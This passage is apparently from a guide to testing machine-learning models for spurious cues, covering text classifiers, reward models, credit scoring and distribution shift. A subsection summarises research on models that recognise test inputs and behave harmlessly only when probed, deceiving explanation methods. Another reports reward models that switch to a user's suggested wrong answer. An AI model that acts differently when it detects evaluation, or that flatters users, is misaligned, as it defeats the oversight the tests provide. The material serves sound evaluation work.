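The size of a change is also hard to measure. A tester can count the changed words, but adding the single word "not" may reverse a review's opinion, while replacing 20 place names may leave it unchanged.

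### A director's name that predicts praise

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls Spielberg a great storyteller but adds that "this time he just didn't do it for me". A classifier marks the review favourable because his name occurs mostly in favourable reviews in the training data. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), a classifier trained on film reviews gave large positive weights to "spielberg", "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name identifies who made the film and, unlike the other two words, doesn't express an opinion.

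An invented classifier for film reviews adds 1.4 to a review's score for "Spielberg", subtracts 1 for "dull" and ignores all other words. It converts the score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the review is favourable. "Spielberg's latest film is dull" scores 0.4, which gives a probability of 60 per cent. Removing the name lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27 per cent.

### Deleting a word

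Deleting a cue such as a director's name leaves every other word unchanged but often breaks the grammar, and a neural network may respond to the broken sentence instead of the missing name. Replacing "Spielberg's" with "The director's" avoids this. Deleting the wrong word, such as "not", changes the correct label. The rest of the review may also contain a substitute for the cue, such as "Jaws", just as salary deposits can stand in for stated income.

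An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to interpret a loss of accuracy after deletion. Their classifier read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The dataset contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, so gender words predicted the answer. Wang and colleagues masked the cues they had found, such as "she" and "his", at different stages:

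| When the words were masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 97.5% |
| Only in testing | 94.8% |
| Only in training | 92.7% |
| In both | 97.3% |

Masking the words only in testing lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, which suggests that the classifier relied on them. When they were masked in both training and testing, accuracy recovered almost completely, so other words in the biographies were good substitutes. Accuracy was lowest when the words were masked only in training, and that model could not have learned to link them to the occupation. Its errors probably came from the mismatch between training and test texts, which may also explain some of the 2.6-point drop.

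### Misspelling a word

If a tester changes "Spielberg" to "Speilberg", readers still know who made the film. A misspelling doesn't work as a test if it produces another word, as when "trial" becomes "trail". If misspelling a name like Spielberg changes the prediction, the model may have relied on the name or may handle typing errors badly. The tester can separate these explanations by misspelling unimportant words in the same reviews and comparing how the predictions change.

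### Replacing a word with a synonym

Replacing a word with a good synonym preserves the meaning and grammar of a text, so a large change in the classifier's output suggests that it relies on that particular word. In the data used in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), "film" was associated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. The classifier labelled "Really good movie" as negative, and replacing "movie" with "film" would be an easy way to expose the cause.

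Wang and colleagues used synonyms as the last step in an automatic search for cues:

1. Rank the words by the attention that BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, gives them. Attention scores are the weights a network places on different words as it reads a text.
2. Compare the rankings on two kinds of review, such as films and restaurants. "Great" should matter for both, but "Spielberg" only for films.
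3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms and measure the change in accuracy. If it is small, treat the word as a genuine sign of opinion in that field, such as "delicious" for restaurants, and drop it from the list.

They then asked three annotators per word whether it determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the annotators judged to be shortcuts:

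| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The synonym test helped most with film reviews, though the annotators judged that two-thirds of the words left on that list were still not shortcuts. The annotators could judge only whether a word should matter. The evidence that the model used the word comes from the synonym swaps and from the attention scores, which Wang and colleagues warn may not reflect how a model works.

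Some of the swaps were poor. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from unfavourable to favourable, but it also produced the ungrammatical phrase "keeping loaf I made fresh". Another swap changed an iPhone into an iPod, which is a different device. Names are harder to replace. Changing "Spielberg" to "the director of Jaws" keeps the cue, and changing it to "Scorsese" may introduce a new one, so it is safer to try many names and average the results.

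### Inserting an irrelevant cue

Insertion keeps the whole original text. A tester could add "I saw this the day after a Spielberg film" to many reviews and see whether the predictions become more favourable. The added words may not be as neutral as they look. The test can also miss a cue if the prediction is already extreme. In the invented classifier, adding the name to a review that calls a film "superb" raises the probability by only 1.4 percentage points, from 98.2 to 99.6 per cent, while adding it to the review with "dull" raises the probability by 33 points.

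Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted a cue in training data by adding "honestly" to all five-star Yelp reviews, none of the one-star reviews, and 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the two-, three- and four-star reviews. One of the models they trained, BERT, was 63 per cent accurate on test reviews with the same pattern and 36 per cent accurate when the pattern was reversed.

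Larger models from Meta's Llama family also learned the cue, but their scores fell by very different amounts. Zhou and colleagues found that the F1 score averaged over the five ratings fell from 0.51 to 0.47 for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and from 0.72 to 0.16 for one with 13 billion. The experiment shows that these models can learn an irrelevant cue when it is correlated with the ratings in the training data, but not which cues they learn from ordinary reviews.

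Writing style can also be a cue. Zhou and colleagues had another language model rewrite reviews so that high ratings went with formal language and low ratings with casual language. When they reversed the link, the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 0.65 to 0.40. Rewriting changes far more than one word, and they acknowledge that it may have changed the correct rating for some middling reviews.

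### CheckList's invariance and directional tests

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned such operations into a testing routine called CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another. Its directional tests make changes whose effect the tester can predict. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs labelled data, because the tester only compares predictions before and after the change.

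Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa. These are the failure rates on airline tweets, in per cent:

| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Replace neutral words | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Replace place names | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
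| Replace people's names | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add random links and usernames | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The last row shows the directional test, which a model failed if the sentiment rose by more than 0.1. Google's service failed it on more than a third of the tweets. BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 92.7 and 94.8 per cent of held-out film reviews, but adding random links changed their predictions for 11.4 and 7.4 per cent of tweets. Some of these failures may have occurred because the models were trained on film reviews and tested on tweets.

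### Counterfactual edits, contrast sets and HANS

A counterfactual edit changes a text as little as possible to remove or add one cue while keeping the correct label. For example, "Spielberg's latest film is dull" might become "This veteran director's latest film is dull". The opinion and the grammar stay the same, but the writer has to choose new words, which may be cues themselves. "Veteran" could be correlated with praise, just as "Spielberg" is.

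Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. An expert makes a small change to a test case, usually one that changes the correct label, such as replacing "dull" with "gripping", and checks whether the model's prediction changes too. A model that relies on a name such as "Spielberg" may give the same answer to both versions. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* used similar pairs for training. A program turned "Terrible movie" into "Fantastic movie" and reversed the label, so "movie" appeared with both labels. The model's weight on "movie" went from −0.236 to 0.028.

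Tom McCoy and colleagues built HANS in 2019 to test whether natural language inference models rely on word overlap as a cue. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In ordinary datasets, pairs of sentences that share many words often have the label "entailment". HANS includes pairs in which this cue misleads, such as "The banker was praised by the lawyer" and "The banker praised the lawyer".

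In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. BERT was right on 84.6 per cent of ordinary held-out pairs but only 52.4 per cent of HANS, where guessing gives 50. On pairs where the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it, BERT was right 9.5 per cent of the time. RoBERTa was right on 80.5 per cent of those pairs and 74.5 per cent of HANS overall.

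### Finding candidate cues with UNMASK

Researchers had to suspect that models relied on word overlap before they could build HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK in August 2026 to find such cues automatically and then test whether a model uses them. They first gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI in batches of 40, without the labels. For each batch, GPT-4o proposed up to five surface patterns, each with a rule that a computer could run. One rule returned "true" if the second sentence contained any of 21 negation words, such as "no" or "didn't".

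This produced 625 candidate rules. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty ones. After deduplication, 172 rules remained.

A program ran every rule on all 5,000 pairs and looked for associations with each of the three labels. With 516 combinations of rule and label, about 26 would pass an ordinary 5 per cent significance test by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore corrected for the number of tests and required each association to appear again in a separate 30 per cent of the pairs. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts of the data.

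An odds ratio compares the odds that a rule applies to pairs with one label with the odds that it applies to all other pairs. For the negation rule, the published rates imply that in a set of 3,000 pairs, 1,000 per label, the rule would apply to about 316 contradictions and 280 other pairs. The odds are 316 to 684 for contradictions and 280 to 1,720 for the rest, so the odds ratio is about 2.8. Ravuru and Srivastava then ranked the rules by a combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision, merged those that tended to apply to the same pairs, and kept the top ten.

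### From a correlation to a test of the model

UNMASK had so far examined only the data. It then screened each cue by testing the models on counter-examples, which are pairs that contain the cue but for which its usual label is wrong. Suppose a model labels 15 per cent of non-contradictory pairs as contradictions when they contain a negation, but only 5 per cent when they don't. That difference suggests that the model relies on negation, though something else in those pairs could also cause it. All ten cues passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa.

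The final stage edited the cues out. GPT-4o rewrote pairs that had the cue and its usual label, with instructions to keep the label. The program ran the rule again to confirm that the cue had gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the new pair without seeing the intended answer, and GPT-4o tried again if the label was wrong. For each accepted pair, Ravuru and Srivastava calculated the paired shift in the probability of the cue's usual label $y$:

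$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_j).$$

If a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.80 before the edit and 0.65 afterwards, the shift is −0.15. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as confirmed if the average shift was below −0.03 and a paired t-test gave a p-value under 0.01. They repeated the test on three separately trained copies of each model, and the verdicts were the same for all three.

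| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| High share of words in common | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Second sentence much longer | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
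| Negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" etc. in one sentence only | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| "Is", "there" etc., then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" etc., then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
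| "Always", "all" etc., then "never", "none" etc. | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

UNMASK therefore confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Several of BERT's nine cues are closely related, as three are versions of word overlap and five involve absolute or negative words. When several cues occurred in one pair, GPT-4o removed them together, so the same drop could count towards each. For this reason, Ravuru and Srivastava treat each shift as an upper limit on that cue's own effect.

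### A correlation in the data does not prove reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava's main conclusion is that a strong correlation between a cue and a label does not show that a model uses the cue. They cite the cue in the last row of the table, which has the largest odds ratio but is the only one that neither model used, according to their test. This is weak evidence, because they had only 27 edited pairs. The average shift of −7.4 points was as large as some of the confirmed shifts, and they calculated that the test had only a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

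The cue that pairs "is" or "there" with "no" or "none" better shows why each model needs to be tested. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned from the same data, on the same 78 edited pairs. BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by about seven points, while RoBERTa's hardly changed (p = 0.91). Examining the correlation in the data could not have revealed this difference, because it was identical for both models.

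UNMASK confirmed no cues for sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on two sets of film reviews and found ten strongly correlated rules in each, most based on words such as "superb" and "stupid". They could test five rules on one set and eight on the other, and the average shifts were only −0.3 and −0.7 points. They expected this result because such words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect.

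BERT may still use the word "superb". An edit that removes the word but keeps the review favourable has to express the praise in other words, and the model can respond to those. The result also provides little evidence about directors' names, since none of the rules tested them, and it comes from a single training run of one model.

The explanation for sentiment also fits badly with UNMASK's results on toxic online comments. One rule looked for insults such as "idiot", which are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. Yet removing the cues from comments that matched this rule lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, more than for any other rule. Either BERT depends heavily on particular insults, or many of the edited comments were milder. UNMASK also confirmed the other nine cues, mostly involving religion, race or sexual orientation, for both models when GPT-4o removed the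 cues together.

### Edits that a language model writes and checks

UNMASK depends on GPT-4o to write good edits and on Qwen3-32B to reject bad ones. Qwen3-32B matched the majority of human annotators on 80.3 per cent of 1,350 sentence pairs chosen because people disagree about them, and the edited pairs should be easier to label. One reviewer with graduate-level training examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the right label and 98 had removed the cue.

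Among the sentence pairs, 45 of 50 audited edits kept the label, but even a few that change it can noticeably affect the average shift. Suppose an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair by softening "never" to "rarely". A model that classifies both versions correctly might lower its probability of "contradiction" by 80 points. If one edit in ten does this, the average shift is −8 points even if the model uses no shortcut, which is about the same as the shift for most of the contradiction cues. Because the audit covered only 50 of these edits, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent.

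RoBERTa's results make label errors an unlikely explanation for the cue with 78 pairs. RoBERTa was tested on the same edits, so if they had changed the right answer, its probability should have fallen too. For the two contradiction cues confirmed in both models, label errors could explain part of the shift. They are less of a concern for the overlap cues, because those shifts were larger and results on HANS independently show that BERT relies on overlap.

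A rule can also count a cue as removed when only its wording has changed. According to the second sentence in one pair, no temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda because no one knows the style. GPT-4o wrote that they "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The program accepted the edit because its list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, testing it on such edits will underestimate how much it relies on negation.

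The results would be easier to interpret with a control in which GPT-4o rewrites the same pairs to a similar extent but leaves the cue in. The tester could then subtract any shift that these rewrites cause. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search for cues with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of GPT-4o, and its candidates included nine of the original ten cues. They did not repeat the edits with it.

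### Training the model to rely less on the cues

Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to retrain the models. In the most successful method for sentence pairs, a small helper model is given only the cues, and the main model learns to predict what the helper cannot. The method also gives more weight to training pairs with rare combinations of cue and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 percentage points. BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points.

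BERT was still wrong on nearly two-thirds of the HANS pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first. A simpler search for cues also produced much of the improvement. With a plainer version of the training method, BERT scored 60.5 per cent on HANS in one training run using cues found by counting single words, and averaged 63.8 per cent over three runs using UNMASK's cues. This only modestly supports the more elaborate search, because BERT's results on HANS varied a lot between runs.

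### Large language models as judges and reward models

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. Developers now often use a large language model to classify a text or to judge which of two answers is better. They also train reward models, which score answers, and use those scores to train other language models. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain an irrelevant cue, the model trained on those scores may learn to produce that cue.

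Large language models can give different answers to the same text, so a tester needs to measure this variation before changing any cues. In the CV-scoring experiment described earlier, GPT-6 Luna's verdict changed between identical runs in up to 6.0 per cent of cases. If 7 per cent of such verdicts changed after a tester added a misspelling, most of those changes might have happened without it.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models with an inserted cue. The user asks a question and adds a line suggesting an answer. The correct answer doesn't depend on the user's guess, so a reward model that prefers it without the suggestion should still prefer it afterwards. The table shows how often each model switched to the user's wrong answer, in per cent:

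| Reward model | School maths | General exam questions (MMLU) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 30.5 |

The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one on all four sets of questions. But the two Llama models are the same size, and one switched about twice as often as the other on three of the sets, so training matters too. The paper also tests removing the cue by blocking the pattern in each model's internal numbers that separates agreement from disagreement. This cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's switch rate on BigBench from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's on school maths from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent. These models are small by 2026 standards,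 and leading commercial models may behave differently.

Length and style are harder to test because they are sometimes relevant. A longer answer may be better if it contains more useful detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares models with people. For length, structure and jargon, it takes 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, and creates pairs of answers that differ in one of these properties. Its protocol, RATE, rewrites an answer twice so that both versions have been through a language model. This is one way to provide the control that UNMASK lacks.

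The reward models' preferences differed most from people's on vague answers and answers full of jargon, where the mismatch was more than 50 per cent. For structured answers, such as those with lists, it was only about 15 per cent, because people liked them too. Language models used as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. A test that assumed structure was irrelevant would have counted this shared preference for it as a fault.

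Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK's search on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the safety subset, apologetic language had an odds ratio of 25.5 in favour of the preferred answer. In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected. The researchers did not test any reward model on these cues, so the results describe only the data. The apologies may not be a shortcut, since a polite refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request.

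Correcting for one cue can make a reward model worse at its task. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bu and colleagues tested two corrections for length. One balanced the lengths of the answers in the training data, and the other separated length from quality inside the model. Both weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall agreement with human preferences. On questions where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

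## What a passed or failed test can show

A strong response to a cue is not always a fault, and reducing that response does not always improve the model, as the corrections for length in reward models showed.

### False alarms

Suppose a tester raises an applicant's monthly debt payments from $600 to $1,000 to imitate a clerical error. Her predicted risk of default rises from 8 to 11 per cent, and a lender with a cut-off of 10 per cent would refuse her. If higher debt raises the true risk, the perturbation was not label-preserving and the prediction should have risen, so the failed test does not show that the model is fragile.

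Past outcomes are the best check on whether an alarm is genuine, as they are when a model's response has a steep step. If, in large samples, 8.2 per cent of borrowers who paid about $600 a month defaulted, against 10.9 per cent of otherwise similar borrowers who paid about $1,000, the alarm was false. It would have been genuine if both groups had defaulted equally often.

An applicant whose file actually contains the error would still be refused the loan. Retraining can't help her, because the model is right on average about people with that figure in their files, so the lender has to check whether the figure is correct.

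### False passes

A model can also pass because it ignores information that it should use. A model that gives every case the same score is the extreme example, but any model that predicts badly has little accuracy to lose. *Machine Learning Enabled Early Warning System For Financial Distress* (2025) reports a robustness test of boosted trees that predict financial distress. The researchers altered four features, including inflation and the household borrowing rate. The AUC rose from 0.463 to 0.471, although the paper describes the change as a slight degradation and a sign of limited sensitivity to moderate shocks. Both figures are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

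A second model in the same paper sorted cases by severity and was right 99.87 per cent of the time, with or without the changes. This could mean that a feature the researchers did not change reveals the severity. The paper cautions that the structure of the dataset may explain the high scores.

The remedy is to pair each invariance test with a change that ought to move the output, as CheckList's directional tests do for text. In a credit model, the tester could round an applicant's job history to the nearest year and, separately, add a missed payment. Suppose past outcomes suggest that the missed payment should add about five percentage points of risk. Three invented models respond as follows:

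| Model | Change after rounding (points) | Change after a missed payment (points) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5.2 | Responds as it should |
| B | 3.0 | 5.0 | Relies on a trivial detail |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | Almost ignores missed payments |

The rounding test alone would pass both A and C.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) includes a test of the second type. Lowering applicants' credit scores by 10 per cent raised the predicted probability of default by about 0.05, and raising them by 10 per cent lowered it by about 0.035. The paper presents this as confirmation of the model's logic. The predictions moved in the right directions, and a constant model would have failed the test because its predictions would not have moved at all, but only data on actual defaults could show whether the sizes of the changes are right.

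### Excessive invariance

Developers can create false passes by training a model to resist perturbations. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued that neural networks respond too much to irrelevant changes and too little to relevant ones. They could alter the content that defines the class of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations.

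Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why fixing one fault can worsen the other. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the correct label of an input $x$, as judged by people. The smallest change $\Delta$ that gives the input a different correct label has the size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\},$$

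leaving aside inputs that people can't label at all. If developers train the model to keep its answer under every change up to a budget larger than $\varepsilon^*$, it will keep the old answer in some cases where the right one has changed. With a smaller budget, the model may still react to larger changes that are harmless.

Suppose a lender rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1. Entering gross pay instead of net pay moves income by 0.10, while one real missed payment moves the payment record by 0.05. A perturbation budget of 0.10 for every feature trains the model to ignore the missed payment, but a budget below 0.05 leaves it exposed to the income error. Separate budgets of 0.10 for income and zero for the payment record avoid both problems, but they don't help the model distinguish a false rise in income from a real one of the same size.

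Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered images until people would read a different digit, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They then tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original label for 87 per cent of the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

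The model agreed with people on 60 per cent of the images that a program had altered within that limit, but on only 12 per cent of those altered by hand. People had changed their answer for 88 per cent of the hand-altered images, so the 12 per cent figure is what one would expect if the model nearly always kept its original answer. The guarantee could therefore hold while the model kept answers that had become wrong.

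Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure that always separates harmless changes from meaningful ones is as hard as solving the classification task. No simple formula can therefore give a perfect budget, but a lender can still use measured errors to set reasonable limits for individual features. A change of 0.4 in every pixel is also very large, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on small, realistic errors would harm a credit model.

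### Artificial noise and real change

Lenders also want to know whether a model that withstands artificial noise will withstand changes in real data. The largest early study of this question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 image models under 213 conditions, including blurred pictures, deliberate attacks and new, unaltered photographs.

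They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80 per cent on the original test images to 75 per cent on new ones, while another's falls from 90 to 76. The second model is still more accurate on the new images, but it lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what its original accuracy would lead one to expect:

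$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy typically reach on the new images. If ordinary models that score 80 per cent on the original images typically score 70 per cent on the new ones, and those that score 90 per cent typically score 78, the first model has an effective robustness $\rho$ of 5 percentage points and the second has one of −2.

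Models' resistance to artificial changes was a poor guide to their effective robustness on a newly collected set of photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for deliberate attacks. Adversarial training helped models give consistent answers for neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset. However, the adversarially trained versions of one common network were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version.

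The choice of artificial change matters, though. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. More recently, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion for models that label every part of a street scene. They compared performance on artificially altered images with performance on photographs taken in bad weather or at night:

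| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a plausible-looking imitation is not necessarily the best test. These correlations don't contradict the older result, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, and a model that is better in general tends to score higher on both kinds of image. Their result supports using artificial changes to choose between models, but it doesn't show that resistance to noise adds information beyond ordinary accuracy.

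In tabular data, the relationship between features and outcome can change, as well as the features themselves. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) distinguishes changes in this relationship, called Y|X-shifts, from X-shifts, which affect only the inputs. Suppose 5 per cent of borrowers who make many phone calls default this year, but 12 per cent do next year because unreliable borrowers have learned to make more calls. A noise test on this year's loans can't detect this change, because every perturbed case still has this year's outcome.

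Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested how nine recent models handled real differences between groups of cases. Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance on many tables, so they can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. The datasets covered home-equity credit lines, voter turnout and lead in children's blood. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, and models that did better on familiar data generally did better on the other groups too. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about older types of model.

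The evidence from credit data is weaker. Only 278 cases were available to measure performance on familiar credit data, so an AUC of 0.72 would have a standard error of at least 0.03. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting in one place that every model got worse and in another that some improved slightly.

A tester who perturbs only a model's most important features could miss some failures. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) tested tabular foundation models on six datasets on gut bacteria. They left the bacteria that best distinguished patients from healthy people unchanged and altered the rest. Performance still fell, most of all when they replaced zeros with false readings. Tabular foundation models may be unusually prone to this kind of failure, and the study does not show that the same would happen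 with a lender's boosted trees.

Neither study compares artificial noise with real change, but a lender could make that comparison with old loans. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) provides a suitable design, using 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018. The researchers train on loans from before 2010 and evaluate each later year separately. A tester could train 20 models on the early loans, measure their prediction volatility, and check whether the least volatile models lost the least AUC in later years. As in the image study, the comparison should allow for each model's starting accuracy. The time periods must also stay separate. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work on Lending Club data in which researchers warned of leakage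 when time periods are mixed.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently on test inputs than on real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could arrange this deliberately. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by altering features and recording how the output changes. Slack and colleagues built models that judged real people by race or gender but followed a harmless rule when an input looked artificial.

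One dataset describes 1,000 German loan applicants. A model built to deceive the explanation methods LIME and SHAP judged real applicants by gender, but LIME ranked a harmless feature first for 91 per cent of the test applicants. The model also fooled SHAP in most cases. The deception depended on telling artificial inputs from real ones. In data on criminal defendants, both methods revealed the reliance on race when the model could not tell the two kinds of input apart well.

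A fragility test can contain similar clues, such as an income of $45,812.37, 3.14 open accounts or a debt ratio that doesn't match the debts. A vendor could exploit these clues, but a test can also give misleading results when no one intends to deceive. For instance, the lender's software may send applications with mismatched figures to a staff member, so the model's response to them never affects a loan.

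The best defence is to make the test inputs look real. The tester can train a separate classifier to distinguish original applications from perturbed ones, then measure its AUC on new cases. An AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier could not tell them apart, although a better one might. The tester should also mix perturbed applications with real ones instead of submitting 50 near-identical copies in a row. Comparing records before and after a genuine correction is safer still, because both inputs are real. The FTC's study of credit reports did this by obtaining new scores after the bureaus had corrected errors.

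### Testing the test

A test may find nothing because it can't detect the fault. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* describes a way to check for this using a model known to rely on a particular cue. Yilun Zhou and colleagues weakened the links between images and their labels, then added an obvious cue, such as a coloured rectangle for each class. A model that still predicted well had to be using the cue.

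They then checked whether feature-attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a prediction, pointed to the altered area. A perfect method would have placed nearly all the importance there. Most barely reached the 50 per cent expected from random highlighting, and some did worse. The methods were also better at finding a cue than at showing that it was absent. These failure rates apply to image explanations and not to noise tests, but the same check works for a credit model:

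1. Take old loans with equal numbers of defaulters and repayers, and shuffle the outcomes so that no original feature predicts them.
2. Add an invented branch code, 0 or 1, that matches the new outcome in 90 per cent of cases.
3. Train a model and confirm that it is right about 90 per cent of the time on held-out cases.
4. Run the fragility test and see whether the branch code ranks far above every other feature.

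If the tester reverses every branch code, the model's accuracy should fall to about 10 per cent. Raw noise limited to 5 per cent would almost never change the code after rounding, so that test would show no reliance on the code, even though it is the only useful feature.

The tester should also plant weaker cues among features that still predict the outcome, because obvious cues are the easiest to find. If the test detects a strong cue in 19 of 20 trials but a weak one in only seven, a pass is little evidence that a model doesn't rely on weak shortcuts. The tester can also add a column of random numbers to check for false alarms, which the test produces if it often flags that column. For text, the tester can use a classifier trained on reviews in which "honestly" goes with high ratings, as in the experiment described earlier.

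### Choosing a remedy

If a failure survives these checks, the lender has several options:

| Remedy | Main cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the feature | Staff time and slower decisions | Needs a trustworthy record to compare with |
| Constrain its effect | Less benefit for people whose good values are genuine | Smaller errors can still matter |
| Remove it | Lost accuracy | Substitutes may have the same weakness |
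| Retrain the model | Computing time and new validation | May protect only against the changes used in training |

Verification corrects false values and keeps the information in the true ones. Suppose a lender receives 20,000 applications a year and a payslip check costs $15, so checking every application costs $300,000. The lender could instead lower each approved applicant's income by the amount people commonly overstate it, run the model again and check only the applicants it would now refuse. If there are 3,000 of them, the cost falls to $45,000. Checking only the applicants closest to the cut-off could miss those who exaggerate most, because their inflated incomes may put them well above it.

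A constraint is cheaper to operate. Monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy only slightly in the credit datasets described earlier, but they still allow large jumps in the model's output. A cap on a feature's value limits how much that feature can change the output. For example, the lender could treat any unverified income above $80,000 as $80,000. An applicant who earns $120,000 would then get no benefit from the extra $40,000 unless she sent a payslip.

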